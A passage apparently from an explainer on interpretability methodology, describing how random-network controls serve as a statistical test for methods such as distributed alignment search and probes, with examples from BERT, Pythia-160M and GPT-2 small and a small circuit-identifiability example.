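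In practice, a search must find a single direction that works for many pairs, which rules out most of these accidental successes. The number that remain is hard to calculate because activations are not random vectors. The residual stream carries information about the variable through layers that don't use it, and a search can exploit that information on new prompts too. Repeating the search on suitable random networks directly measures how often it still succeeds by accident.

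### Random networks as a statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a standard test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which an interpretability method finds an explanation in a network known to lack the relevant mechanism.

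The test has four steps:

1. Run the full method on the trained network and record its score, T_obs. For DAS, this could be IIA on held-out prompts.
2. Create B randomised versions of the network.
3. Run the full method again on each version, including any training or search, and record the scores.
4. Count how many of these scores are at least as high as T_obs, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

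Suppose DAS reaches 85% on a trained network and is then run on 20 random versions of it. If none of them reaches 85%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the 85% is poor evidence that training produced the variable. The test is valid for any number of random versions, but using more allows smaller values of p. The search for a direction has to be rerun on each random version, because testing the trained network's direction on them would show only that it doesn't transfer.

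The paper's own experiments use probes, which are classifiers that read a property from activations without changing them. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing in every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer's results differed significantly from those for 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, the results differed significantly from those for the random versions only in the middle layers.

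In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the input embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers did better than random ones, clearly so by the end. Much of what a probe finds is therefore already in the input, and comparing trained layers with random ones shows how much training adds. Evidence that patching searches have the same weakness comes from Sutter and colleagues and from the random MLP layer in GPT-2 small.

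As a control, researchers can randomise all the weights, reinitialise one block, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that each of these controls answers a different question. For a claim about one MLP layer, randomising all the weights may be too lenient, because it also destroys the later components that would respond to a dormant direction. Replacing only that layer's weights, as in the GPT-2 small control, keeps those later components intact. A random rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, but not for testing DAS if the next layer undoes the rotation, because DAS can learn to undo it too.

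*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. In its smallest example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets the nodes outside a proposed circuit to zero, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied.

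An additional intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0, makes the network output 1, which rules out {B}. The same test on B rules out {A}. Here the experimenter knows which nodes to try, but in a large model, redundant routes may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.
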